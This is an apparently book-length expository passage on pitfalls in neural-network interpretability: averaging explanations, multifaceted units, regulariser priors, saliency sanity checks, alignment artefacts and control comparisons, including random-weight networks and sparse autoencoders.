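Opposite facets can cancel completely when explanations are averaged. The unit ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) responds equally to x and −x. Perturbations from positive inputs point up and those from negative inputs point down. With equal numbers of each, the average is zero, even though every perturbation is a correct explanation.

The average can look fine even when it omits a rare facet. If 90 inputs have the gradient (1, 0) and 10 have the gradient (0, 1), the average is (0.9, 0.1), which has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the common facet and 0.11 with the rare one. The similarities between individual perturbations are more informative, if the researcher looks at all of them and not only at their mean. In this example, 82% of the pairs have a similarity of exactly 1 and the other 18% have exactly 0, as two separate groups would produce. The mean alone,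 0.82, could also describe one moderately noisy facet.

Averaging images can weaken the response of one unit but not another, even in the same layer. In *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018) generated six varied images for each unit in the early and middle layers of the image classifier VGG-19, then averaged them two at a time. One unit responded to a circular shape in a particular place and still responded strongly to the averages. Another responded to a dark grid wherever the lines were. Averaging two grids with lines in different places blurred the pattern, and the unit's activation fell substantially. Researchers can check any average of whole images by running it through the network and comparing the unit's activation with its activations for the images that were averaged.

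### Rewarding differences between the images

Cadena and colleagues needed a special method to get six varied images, because repeated runs of activation maximisation tend to produce the same one. They illustrate the problem with complex cells, neurons in the visual cortex that respond to stripes of a particular direction and width wherever the light and dark bands fall. In a realistic model of such a cell, every position of the bands gives at least 80% of the maximum response, but one position gives a slightly stronger response than the rest. Four of six runs from random noise arrived at that position. This recurrence would suggest that the cell requires the bands to be there, even though it differs from simpler cells precisely because it responds strongly wherever they fall.

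They therefore optimised a batch of images together, maximising

Σ a(xᵢ) + α Σ log P(xᵢ) + λ min d(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where a(xᵢ) is the activation, P(xᵢ) is the probability of the image under a model of natural images, and the last term is the distance between the two most similar images in the batch. They measured this distance in the activations of the preceding layer.

They used the smallest distance because a large average distance doesn't guarantee variety. Six images with bands at evenly spaced positions around a full cycle have the same average squared distance as three copies of one image and three copies of its opposite. The smallest distance between two images is zero in the set with copies, so only the evenly spaced set scores well.

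The weight λ sets how much activation to give up for variety. There is no general answer to how far apart two images should be or how to measure that distance, questions that Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) raise in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*. Cadena and colleagues used the largest λ that kept the average activation above 90% of its maximum, a threshold they chose by looking at the images. For units in one layer of VGG-19, this rule increased the smallest distance between the images by a factor of 2 to 100.

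A recurring feature is stronger evidence when a batch of images is optimised with a reward for differing from one another than when the images come from ordinary repeated runs. If all six images in such a batch still contain a dark grid on a lighter background, the grid is probably needed to activate the unit, and the background colour, which varies, probably is not. The method can still be responsible for what recurs, but it is no longer pushing the images towards each other.

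### Sorting the inputs or the explanations into groups

If a researcher suspects that a unit has several facets, it makes sense to separate them before combining anything. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, sort the inputs. For a hidden unit, they take the 1,000 images, out of 50,000, that activate it most strongly and then:

1. They record the activations of the unit's layer for each image and compress them to two numbers, so that images the network treats as similar are close together.
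2. They divide the images into k groups with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each image to the nearest of k centres and moves the centres until the groups stop changing.
3. They average the 15 images nearest to each centre.
4. They start activation maximisation from each average.

The average is only a starting point here, so its blur matters little. For the output unit "bell pepper", the results from all the training images of that class included a single red pepper, a group of red peppers, and green peppers on the plant. The results for "grocery store" included rows of produce and the front of a shop.

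The researcher sets the number of groups, k, by hand, so it is not evidence of how many facets the unit has. The optimisation may also leave the facet it started from. In one case, runs that started from a white photocopier and from a truck both produced the same yellow dog. In another, a photograph of a stuffed pepper turned into a whole pepper. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the unit may ignore the stuffing, or that whole peppers may be so common that the optimisation drifts towards them from almost any starting point. The final images can therefore look alike even if the unit responds to both kinds of input. Görgün and colleagues also group the inputs for polysemantic units, using k-means on 1,000 image patches, and make one image for each group.

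Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) groups the explanations instead. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors* introduced it in 2019 to find out whether a classifier reaches its decisions in several different ways. The explanations are heatmaps from layer-wise relevance propagation. This method divides the class score among the neurons in the layer below in proportion to their contributions, and repeats the division layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. As Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, explain, SpRAy then links each heatmap to its most similar neighbours, giving two heatmaps h and h′ the similarity

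exp(−‖h − h′‖² / 2σ²)

where σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. From this network of links it calculates a few coordinates for each heatmap (the eigenvectors of a matrix called the graph Laplacian), and an ordinary clustering algorithm finds groups in these coordinates.

In an experiment on handwritten digits, Delzer and Bender coloured half of the zeros red and left all other digits white. The heatmaps for the zeros formed two clearly separate groups, because the classifier recognised the red zeros by colour and the white ones by shape. Averaging the heatmaps for all the zeros would have mixed the two groups.

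SpRAy can also suggest how many groups there are, which k-means can't do by itself. If the links form three unconnected pieces, exactly three of the matrix's eigenvalues are zero. Real data rarely separates this cleanly, but the number of small eigenvalues before a jump still suggests the number of groups, and *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) recommends looking for this jump. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) does this for a classifier of brain scans and averages the heatmaps only within each group, which avoids most of the problems with averaging over facets.

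Clusters of explanations can simply reproduce clusters in the inputs, so it helps to cluster the inputs separately and compare the two. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) did this for recordings of a network playing the video games Breakout and Video Pinball. Clustering the heatmaps separated important phases of the game that were harder to distinguish from the game frames.

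Applying SpRAy to a hidden unit's explanations raises two difficulties. First, heatmaps of the same feature in different places look different, so the groups may reflect position instead of content. Delzer and Bender note that relevance values from deeper layers can give better results, because the channels there tend to separate different kinds of content. Second, rare facets are a problem, because Delzer and Bender report that SpRAy works poorly when one group is much smaller than the others. For example, if the researcher links every heatmap to its ten nearest neighbours, a facet with only five heatmaps can't form a group of its own, since each of the five is also linked to heatmaps outside the facet.

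Most heatmaps explain a class score, which depends on many units. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) restricts the backward calculation to paths through a chosen channel, so that the heatmap shows only what that channel contributed to the class. It also collects, for each class, the images in which the channel contributed most. Channel 361 in a late layer of a version of VGG-16 contributed to the class "safe" by responding to white lettering in watermarks. It did the same for "whistle", "mop" and "can opener", whose photographs often had similar watermarks. For "puma" it responded to whiskers, and for "spider web" to the web. A researcher who used only photographs of safes would have repeatedly found lettering and missed the whiskers and webs.

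### Several descriptions of one unit

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) gives each unit in a language model five descriptions instead of the usual one. PRISM takes 1,000 passages from the top 1% of the unit's activations and uses a separate language model to convert each passage to a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then divides the passages into five groups with k-means. Another language model reads the 20 most strongly activating passages in each group and describes what they have in common. One neuron in GPT-2 XL, which earlier work had listed as possibly responding to a single thing, received descriptions that included quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles.

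To test a description, the paper had a language model write ten texts that fitted it and compared their activations with those of 1,000 random texts. The score is the probability that a fitting text activates the unit more than a random one does, so 0.5 is chance. For GPT-2 XL, the best of each unit's five descriptions scored 0.85 on average, while an older method with one description per unit scored 0.64. But picking the best of five raises the score by itself. When the paper had the language model describe random groups of random passages, the best of five descriptions still scored 0.68. That is the fair comparison for 0.85, and it leaves a real but smaller improvement. The average over all five of each unit's original descriptions was 0.65, about the same as the older method.

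The experiment with random groups also shows that describing a group does not measure how often a feature recurs in it. The language model is told to describe the common pattern in 20 passages, and it will usually come up with one. To measure recurrence, a researcher would have to check the description against each passage separately and count how many fit.

PRISM measures how polysemantic a unit is by the average similarity of its five descriptions. A low similarity can mean that the unit responds to five different things or that the descriptions are bad. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the five descriptions of a unit were often about as dissimilar as five descriptions taken from other units, and their average score on the activation test was only 0.52, so it would be rash to conclude that Llama's neurons are especially polysemantic. The comparison with human judgement is also limited. One of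 the paper's co-authors labelled the groups for six units without seeing the machine's descriptions. The resulting ratings correlated highly with the automatic ones, but with only one rater, we can't know whether two people would have agreed.

### One feature with several facets, or several features

Finding two groups doesn't show whether the unit is polysemantic. Red and green peppers are facets of one feature, while cats and cars are probably two features. Other cases are less clear, such as a unit in a late layer whose optimised image looked like a mixture of a turtle and a scuba diver. The 15 images that activated it most also included whales and sharks. Nguyen and colleagues, who found the unit, suggest that it may detect "something underwater", but also that their groups may have been too coarse to separate turtles from divers. Two other explanation methods did not settle the question.

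A common name isn't enough, because a broad enough name will fit any collection. "Something underwater" is a useful hypothesis only if it rules things out. It implies that a shipwreck should activate the unit, even though no shipwreck was used to form the hypothesis, and that a turtle on a beach should activate it much less than one in the sea. If both turtles activate the unit equally and the shipwreck doesn't activate it, "turtles and divers" is the better description. Similarly, "thin white strokes" would cover the lettering, whiskers and webs of channel 361, and it predicts that the channel will respond to white thread on dark cloth.

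Intermediate cases are informative too. Compare the earlier cat-and-car unit, f, with a second unit, g:

f = ReLU(c − 1) + ReLU(k − 1) and g = ReLU(c + k − 1)

Both have an activation of 2 for a clear cat (c = 3, k = 0) and for a clear car (c = 0, k = 3). Halfway between, at c = k = 1.5, f falls to 1 while g stays at 2. A unit's activation should therefore dip between two facets if it detects them as separate features, and stay high if it responds to something they share. This test requires meaningful intermediate images. An orange pepper is halfway between a red and a yellow one, but a pixel-by-pixel blend of two photographs may not depict anything. The grid unit in VGG-19 responded less to blends of two grids even though it responds to only one kind of texture.

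A researcher can also check which channels in earlier layers produce the response to each facet. A shared feature is more likely than separate ones if the same channels produce both responses, and less likely if channels for whiskers and fur produce one while channels for headlights produce the other. This evidence isn't decisive, because a unit could combine very different parts into one useful category, as a "grocery store" unit has to do with oranges and shop fronts.

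### Why low recurrence is weak evidence of absence

If a unit has five equally common facets, each appears in only a fifth of its explanations, and a rule that requires a feature to appear in eight out of ten explanations will reject all five. Recurrence can also be low because the feature moves around the image, because the optimisation stops before it has added anything visible, or because the raters have no word for what they see.

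Low recurrence is stronger evidence that a unit doesn't detect a feature when the method succeeds more often with units that do. In the earlier invented example, fur recurred for 90% of the channels that detect it and 30% of those that don't, and the odds before seeing any explanations were 1 to 9. If fur does not recur, the odds are multiplied by 0.1/0.7, and the probability that the channel detects fur falls from 10% to under 2%. But if many fur detectors also respond to other things, so that fur recurs for only 40% of them, the odds are multiplied by 0.6/0.7, and the probability falls only to about 9%.

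Both figures concern only fur, so the channel might still detect curves, or fur and car headlights together. Before giving up on the channel, a researcher should look at the similarities between pairs of explanations. If they fall into a high group and a low group, the channel probably has facets that need separate explanations. If they are all near zero, it is worth trying a similarity measure that ignores position and checking whether each perturbation raised the activation at all.

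## How the method can make explanations look alike

Averaging cannot remove m, the part of each perturbation that the method would add for any unit. It can come from several sources, each of which leaves its own signs: the regulariser, the optimisation, the way a heatmap is calculated, the way the researcher lines up the explanations, or the person who describes them.

### A prior that all units share

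A regulariser favours some images over others regardless of the unit, so it acts as a prior over images. In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues show this for L2 decay, which shrinks every pixel value slightly at each step. If pixel values are measured relative to the average training image, this is the same as assuming a Gaussian distribution of images centred on that average.

A linear unit with weights w makes the consequences easy to calculate. Suppose that a researcher maximises

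w·x − λ‖x − μ‖²

where μ is the image that the prior favours and λ is the strength of the prior. The gradient is w − 2λ(x − μ). Setting it to zero gives the maximum:

x* = μ + w/(2λ)

The result is the prior's image, μ, plus a scaled copy of the weights. Suppose two unrelated units have weights w₁ and w₂, and that μ, w₁ and w₂ are mutually perpendicular and of length 1. With λ = 1, the two results are μ + w₁/2 and μ + w₂/2. Their dot product is 1, all of it from μ, and each has a squared length of 1 + 1/4 = 1.25. Their cosine similarity is therefore 1/1.25 = 0.8, even though the weights are perpendicular. Subtracting μ leaves w₁/2 and w₂/2, which have a similarity of 0.

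A researcher who examined only the first unit would get μ + w₁/2 every time and could not tell which part of it was μ. The strength of the prior makes a large difference:

| λ | Similarity between the results for two unrelated units | Similarity between a result and its own unit's weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.24 |

Appearing in the results for unrelated units and becoming more prominent as λ increases are therefore both signs that a pattern comes from the prior.

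Researchers rarely know μ exactly, but they can estimate it by averaging the results for many units. With 100 mutually perpendicular units, the weights mostly cancel in the average. Once the average is subtracted, the similarity between any two results is −1/99, or almost zero. However, the subtraction also removes anything the units really share. If all 100 units responded to fur, fur would be part of the average, so subtracting it would remove fur from every explanation. In this example, the researcher could avoid the problem by setting w to zero, which leaves only μ.

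Subtraction works here because the prior adds an image. A smoothness penalty removes fine detail from every image, and subtraction can't restore it. *Feature Visualization* points out that blurring the image at each step discourages real edges along with noise. A unit that responds to thin stripes and a unit that responds to smooth patches could then produce similar blurry images. The researcher would have to weaken the penalty to see the difference.

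### Regularisers and generators in practice

Nguyen and colleagues compare several regularisers on the "bell pepper" output of the image classifier CaffeNet. With simple regularisers, pieces of pepper appear all over the image. To get a more coherent object, researchers have concentrated the changes near the centre of the image or started from an average of real photographs. The scattered pieces suggest that shiny green skin could be enough to activate the unit, but someone who saw only whole, centred peppers might conclude that it requires the whole vegetable. If single, centred objects also appear for most other units, the method probably causes that layout.

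Researchers still have reason to use regularisers. *Feature Visualization* reports that the fine patterns in unregularised images persist even with a carefully tuned step size. Nobody could count how often fur recurs in such images. Unregularised images also share artefacts. Many networks reduce the size of their layers by skipping positions or pooling neighbouring ones, and each such operation puts a checkerboard pattern into the gradient. I therefore expect some of the same texture in unregularised images, whichever unit they are made for.

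A prior that applies equally to every unit is easier to correct for, because a researcher can measure it on other units.

Image generators are the strongest priors. In the method that Nguyen and colleagues describe, a generator network trained to produce realistic reconstructions of ImageNet photographs turns a list of 4,096 numbers into an image. Activation maximisation changes these numbers instead of the pixels, so it can produce only images that the generator can draw. The colours and shapes look much more natural, but according to the survey, it becomes unclear whether a feature comes from the generator or from the network under study. For example, the images for a unit that detects television screens also showed people on the screens. The unit may respond to the people, or the generator may have added them because it had learned from photographs of televisions.

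Two of the survey's examples suggest that the generator does not fully determine what the images show. When Nguyen and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs with swapped colour channels, the generated images had the swapped colours too. They also searched for images that would make a captioning network report a bird sitting on a branch, and got branches without birds. A generator that just completed familiar scenes would probably have drawn the bird. They then edited the bird out of a real photograph, and the network still reported a bird. The photograph test is more convincing because the photograph never passed through the generator.

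If no such test is possible, the researcher can switch to a generator trained on different photographs. A feature that disappears probably came from the first generator, provided that the second one can produce it.

### Runs that end in the same place

In the linear example, agreement between runs from different random starts is not independent confirmation, because every run converges to the same image, x*. Each step multiplies the distance between the current image and x* by 1 − 2ηλ, where η is the step size. With λ = 1 and η = 0.1, this factor is 0.8, so about 11% of the distance remains after 10 steps and about 0.001% after 50. Fifty starts would then produce nearly identical images, with the same μ in each.

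Stopping early causes a different problem if every run starts from the same average photograph, because 11% of that photograph is still in every result after 10 steps. Saving the images at several steps helps show where a similarity came from. If the runs start out different and grow more alike, they are converging on the same maximum. If the shared pattern is clearest at the beginning and then fades, it came from the starting image.

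Most units have many local maxima, and how the researcher represents the image can affect which one a run reaches. *Feature Visualization* adjusts spatial frequencies and decorrelated colours instead of individual pixels. This does not move the maxima, but it may lead the optimisation to different ones. Repeating some runs with another representation is therefore worthwhile, because a feature that recurs with only one representation may depend on the path the optimisation took.

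### Two routes to a high activation

Optimised images can also resemble each other in ways that have little to do with how the network processes photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested this on output units of InceptionV1, because everyone knows what a "cat" output should respond to. For each earlier layer, they measured how similar the activations were for three kinds of pairs:

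- two photographs of the same class
- two photographs of different classes
- a photograph and an optimised image for the same class

The similarities were rescaled so that photographs of the same class scored 1 and photographs of different classes scored 0. In the first two thirds of the layers, the optimised images scored roughly 0, so an optimised image of a cat was about as similar to a photograph of a cat as a photograph of a pizza would be. The score rose only in the last third.

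A reviewer asked whether any unusual image would do this badly, so Geirhos and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other collections of photographs, one with no ImageNet classes. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same class in these collections were much more similar to each other than the optimised images were to ordinary photographs. So an ordinary change of dataset can't explain the result, although the optimised images may be far more unusual than either collection.

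The experiment covered ten classes, one network and one visualisation method, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to hidden units, especially in early layers. Passing the test would also not be enough to show what a unit detects. Geirhos and colleagues note that a realistic optimised image of cows on grass would pass even if the unit responded only to the grass.

Suppose that image optimisation worked perfectly, so that a researcher knew exactly which inputs gave a unit's highest and lowest activations, and what those activations were. Guessing the midpoint for any other input would be wrong by at most half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, no way of using this information can guarantee a smaller error, or even a correct answer about whether the new input's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

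Finding the input that maximises a unit's activation does not determine how the unit responds to other inputs, even if the researcher knows that the activation never falls as the input increases. On inputs between 0 and 1, the functions x¹⁰ and 1 − (1 − x)¹⁰ both rise from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, but at x = 0.5 the first is about 0.001 and the second about 0.999. Repeated optimisation runs that all end at x = 1 would not distinguish the two functions.

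These are worst cases, and Geirhos and colleagues leave open how often training produces such functions. They acknowledge that people given optimised images can predict better than chance which of two photographs strongly activates a unit, at least when one activation is very high and the other very low. The theory allows for this, but it also implies that success with some units doesn't guarantee success with others. Across 84 units, people did better with those whose gradient changed direction less at the start of the optimisation (rank correlation of −0.36). A second measure of the path's straightness was unrelated to how well people did, so the evidence that more linear units are easier to interpret is weak.

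Geirhos and colleagues recommend using optimised images to form hypotheses, not to confirm them. They also show that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualisations are misleading but its behaviour on ordinary images hardly changes.

### Heatmaps that redraw the input

Some attribution methods produce recognisable heatmaps because they copy much of the input. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced two tests for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from output to input, and recalculated the heatmap after each layer. In the second, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised over 95% of them. Such a network has not learned how the images relate to their true labels, so its heatmaps should differ from those of one trained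 on the correct labels.

The methods differed greatly in the test with random weights:

| Method | How it makes the heatmap | Effect of random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Measures how the class score changes with each pixel | Clear change |
| GradCAM | Weights the channels of the last convolutional layer by their average gradients | Clear change |
| Gradient × input | Multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value | Signs change, but the object stays visible |
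| Integrated gradients | Combines gradients at points between a blank image and the input, and multiplies by the difference between the two | Signs change, but the object stays visible |
| Guided backpropagation | Discards negative gradients on the way back through each ReLU | Almost no change |
| Guided GradCAM | Multiplies the GradCAM and guided backpropagation heatmaps | Almost no change |

With gradient × input and integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised many layers. The rank correlation with the original heatmap stayed high when the researchers ignored the signs of the values, but fell to zero almost immediately when they included them. Heatmaps from the networks trained on shuffled labels also showed the shape of the input.

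Multiplying by the input explains much of this. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the black pixels have a value of zero, so gradient × input is zero there whatever the weights are, and only the digit can appear in the heatmap.

A network's architecture can produce outlines even without this multiplication. Adebayo and colleagues considered a network that applies one random 3 × 3 filter across the image, passes the results through a ReLU and adds them up. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nearby ReLUs are active. In a uniform region they are all active or all inactive, so the gradient is constant, but at an edge the pattern changes. The heatmap therefore shows edges although the network has learned nothing. An ordinary edge detector, which uses no network, produced images strikingly similar to some of the heatmaps.

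These experiments explained class scores, but the same problem could easily affect hidden units. Guided backpropagation applied to fifty photographs of dogs would probably outline the dog in each one for almost any unit. Similar heatmaps for different units on the same photograph are a sign of this problem.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the outcome of the test with random weights depends on the images. On pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label, both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted that object and passed. In a photograph of a single object, a good heatmap may look much like a mere outline, so a method can fail the test partly because of the photographs.

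Passing the test can be equally misleading. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) finds that heatmaps made of random noise score well because they change completely each time. It also argues that the test rewards a change in the heatmap even when randomising some layers has little effect on the network's output, in which case a faithful explanation perhaps shouldn't change much. A method can also pass while adding patterns of its own. SmoothGrad, for example, averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) counts it among the methods that pass, but notes that SmoothGrad's heatmaps for a randomised network look like the output of a noisy edge detector.

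Researchers still use the test, sometimes to support stronger claims than it can justify. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found that its heatmaps changed a lot when the weights were randomised, and took this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. But the change shows only that the heatmaps depend on the weights, and noise would also have passed the test.

### Aligning and cropping

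Aligning explanations before averaging them can create a pattern that they don't share. Electron microscopists face this problem when they reconstruct molecules from thousands of very noisy images, because they often shift each image to match a template before averaging. If the images contain only noise and the template is a picture of Einstein, the average looks like Einstein, an effect that Balanov, Huleihel and Bendory (2024) analyse in *Einstein from Noise*.

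Suppose, for example, that the template has two pixels, bright on the left and dark on the right, and that each image consists of two random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best alignment always puts the larger number on the left. The aligned images therefore average about 0.56 on the left and −0.56 on the right, which is the template's pattern. Without alignment, both averages would approach zero.

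More data makes the false result clearer. Balanov and colleagues prove that the average's Fourier phases, which largely determine where its edges are, converge to those of the template as the number of images grows. Yin and Ling (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of the Structure from Noise Phenomenon in Generalized Procrustes Problems*, reach a similar conclusion for a related alignment problem and find that the bias persists when the data contains a weak signal. The effect was central to a dispute mainly over whether the images used for an HIV structure published in 2013 contained anything other than noise.

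A researcher who shifts explanations to match a picture of a curve before averaging them takes the same risk. Selecting patches is also risky. *Structure from Noise* (2025) shows that picking out the patches of pure noise that best match a template also reproduces the template. Researchers do something similar when they crop photographs around the point where a unit is most active, with the unit itself as the template. For a linear unit, the average of patches selected from noise would resemble its weights, which correctly describe the unit. But the average would be just as clear if the weights were random, so its clarity doesn't show that the unit learned anything from training. Cropping also puts the pattern in the same place every time, so its position in the crops isn't evidence about the unit.

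Microscopists have developed safeguards that would also work here. *High-resolution noise substitution to measure overfitting and validate resolution* explains one, which is to process two halves of the data independently and compare the results. The halves must not share a template, or the template itself would make the results agree. The paper's own method replaces the fine detail in the data with noise and repeats the procedure to measure how much detail the procedure creates by itself.

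### Finding a theme in any set

Even if the images and heatmaps contain no artifacts, the person or language model that describes them can introduce a recurring theme, and having many possible themes to choose from makes this easy. Suppose that a theme such as "curved edges" has a 30% chance of appearing in any one explanation, whatever the unit. The chance that it appears in at least eight of ten explanations is about 0.16%. But if that person or model can choose among 1,000 such themes, and they occur independently, the chance that at least one appears in eight or more is about 80%.

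*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a well-known case of this mistake. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs, because the researchers had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. The paper deliberately repeats the error with a language model that has random weights. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, some of the model's activation patterns correlated with whether a sentence was positive or negative strongly enough to pass the usual 5% significance threshold.

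Correcting for the number of tests would remove those correlations. A reader's freedom to choose a theme is harder to correct for, because nobody has a list of all the themes the reader might have named.

A researcher can test the reader by including some sets that each combine explanations from many different units, without revealing which sets these are. The reader must be allowed to answer "no common theme." If the reader names a theme for 15 of 20 mixed sets, they would probably name one for the real set even if its explanations had nothing in common.

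## Comparing the unit with controls

A researcher can test the reader with mixed sets of explanations, and can test the whole procedure by putting a control through exactly the same steps as the unit. Suppose curves appear in nine of a unit's ten explanations. If they also appear in nine of ten explanations for most controls, the result is not evidence of anything that distinguishes the unit from those controls. The choice of control therefore determines which causes of the recurrence the comparison can rule out.

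### Choosing a control

| Control | How to make it | What a researcher can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Random input sets | Replace the inputs that activate the unit with random ones from the probing set | Whether the feature is simply common in the probing set |
| Shuffled activations | Keep the unit's activations but assign them to inputs at random | Whether the score depends on which inputs activate the unit |
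| Random directions | Replace the unit with a randomly weighted combination of the layer's neurons | Whether the unit differs from an arbitrary direction in the same layer |
| Other units of the layer | Pick neurons or channels at random from the same layer | Whether the feature is specific to this unit |
| Networks with random weights | Use a unit from a network with the same architecture but random weights | Whether training produced the response |

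Random input sets and shuffled activations are often equivalent controls. If a researcher shuffles a unit's activations on 10,000 photographs, the 20 photographs that end up with the highest activations are a random 20. Shuffling is more useful for scores that depend on all the activations, such as the correlation between a unit's activation and the presence of Arabic script. It keeps the same activation values, including any very large ones that could produce a high correlation by chance. In a language model, shuffling whole passages is better than shuffling single tokens, because neighbouring tokens often have similar activations. Shuffling single tokens would destroy that pattern, so the shuffled correlations would vary too little and an ordinary correlation could look exceptional.

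Neither control works for activation maximisation, which needs a unit that responds to new images. A shuffled list of numbers has no gradient.

Comparing a unit with the rest of its layer can be too strict. InceptionV1 has a family of curve neurons, so "curves" would recur as an explanation for several neurons besides the one under study. This would show that detecting curves is not specific to that neuron, but it would not be a reason to doubt that the neuron detects them.

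The controls also need the same settings as the unit, and random directions need a comparable scale too. Doubling all the weights in a random direction doubles its activations. Maximising 2a(x) − λR(x) gives the same image as maximising a(x) − (λ/2)R(x), so this doubling effectively halves the strength of the regulariser. Because that strength affects how similar the images for different units look, the researcher should first scale each random direction so that its activations vary about as much as the unit's.

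### Random directions in a trained network

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, used random directions to question the practice of interpreting neurons one at a time. For each neuron, they looked at the images that activated it most strongly. For each random direction, they looked at the images with the largest value of

v₁φ₁(x) + v₂φ₂(x) + …

where φᵢ(x) is the activation of neuron i on image x, and the v's are random weights. They used images that the network had not seen in training.

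In a network that classified handwritten digits, the images that most strongly activated one neuron shared a round stroke at the bottom, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. In AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier, the photographs that most strongly activated a given neuron or random direction also seemed to share a theme. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that single neurons are no better than random directions for finding out what a layer represents. But they judged the images by eye, showed only a few rows of them, and reported no counts or independent raters.

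Random directions can look coherent when a layer has already grouped its inputs. Suppose that a layer has two neurons, whose activations are close to (3, 1) for every handwritten 2 and close to (1, 3) for every 5. In the direction (v₁, v₂), the activation is about 3v₁ + v₂ for the 2s and v₁ + 3v₂ for the 5s, so the 2s have higher activations whenever v₁ is greater than v₂. For almost any direction, the ten images with the highest activations will then be either all 2s or all 5s. Their coherence is evidence that the layer groups the digits, but hardly any evidence about what the direction detects.

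Two findings count against the conclusion of Szegedy and colleagues. Bau and colleagues, who introduced Network Dissection in 2017, rotated a layer of AlexNet, replacing its channels with an equal number of random directions at right angles to one another. A rotation loses no information, so a classifier could work equally well with the rotated layer. The rotated layer had far fewer concept detectors, though it should have had about as many if the detectors were only a by-product of the information in the layer. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert also observed that random directions seem interpretable less often than neurons do.

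These findings are compatible. The top-ranked images can look coherent for the reason just given, while Network Dissection is a harder test because it uses outlined concepts. However, it counts a direction as a failure if the direction responds reliably to something without a label. We might also expect single neurons to be special in such a network, because a ReLU acts on each neuron separately. This reason is weaker for the residual stream of a language model, which is the list of numbers for each token that successive layers read and add to.

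A difference in averages between channels and random directions isn't enough to support a claim about one channel, because some random directions do better than some channels. The researcher still needs to compare that channel with random directions, using the same method and the same rule for counting.

### Sparse autoencoders on networks with random weights

A random direction in a trained network can still reflect what the network has learned, so a researcher has to repeat the procedure on a network with random weights to find out whether training produced a response.

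Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this for SAEs. An earlier version of the paper had the title *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, so citations of the two titles refer to the same work. They used five Pythia language models, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and made SAEs for these versions of each:

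- the trained model
- a model with random weights, drawn to have the same mean and variance as the weights in each part of the trained model
- a similar model that kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the input
- the model as it was before training
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of every embedding, so that two occurrences of the same word had nothing in common

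They took 100 units at random from each SAE. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote an explanation of each unit based on passages that activated it. The model then received passages with highlighted tokens and used the explanation to judge whether those tokens had activated the unit. The score is the probability that the model ranks a correctly highlighted example above an incorrectly highlighted one, so 0.5 is chance.

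For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the version with noise for embeddings scored close to chance. For the smaller models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones. This fits with Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that such scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

The random networks did well because random weights do not make a network's activations random. The same word always starts with the same embedding, and the network always applies the same calculations to it. Suppose that the input to a layer is a sum of a few features, each with its own direction:

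x = z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + …

If the layer multiplies x by a matrix W, the result is z₁(Wf₁) + z₂(Wf₂) + …, which is still a sum of a few features with the same z's but new directions, and an SAE can find those directions. Real layers also contain operations such as ReLUs, but toy experiments by Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks preserve this kind of structure and may even sharpen it. The experiments don't show which of these effects matters more in language models. Replacing the embeddings with noise removes the structure at the start, which explains why that version scored so badly.

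Some units in control networks respond to a string of letters regardless of its meaning. In a network with random weights, one unit was active on the token "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The token recurred in every example, but the language model described the unit as responding to nouns for people or entities with authority over something. In a model before training, another unit was active on "trainers", whether the word meant coaches or shoes.

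To measure this, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each unit's activation was spread over different tokens. If pₜ is the share of the unit's total activation that falls on token t, the entropy is

H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

The entropy of a unit's activation across tokens is 0 if the unit is active on only one token and 3 bits if its activation is spread evenly over eight. In the trained models, this entropy tended to rise in later layers. It was generally lower in the random versions and didn't rise in the same way. The largest trained model also had high-entropy units whose explanations scored well, whereas in the random versions, units active on many different tokens tended to have poor explanations.

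A unit that responds to "dog", "wolf" and "spaniel" is better evidence of learning than one that responds to "papers", even if their explanations score equally well. But it still needs to be compared with units in a random network. If that network keeps the trained embeddings, words with similar meanings may already have similar embeddings, so a unit could respond to several of them even though the later layers are untrained.

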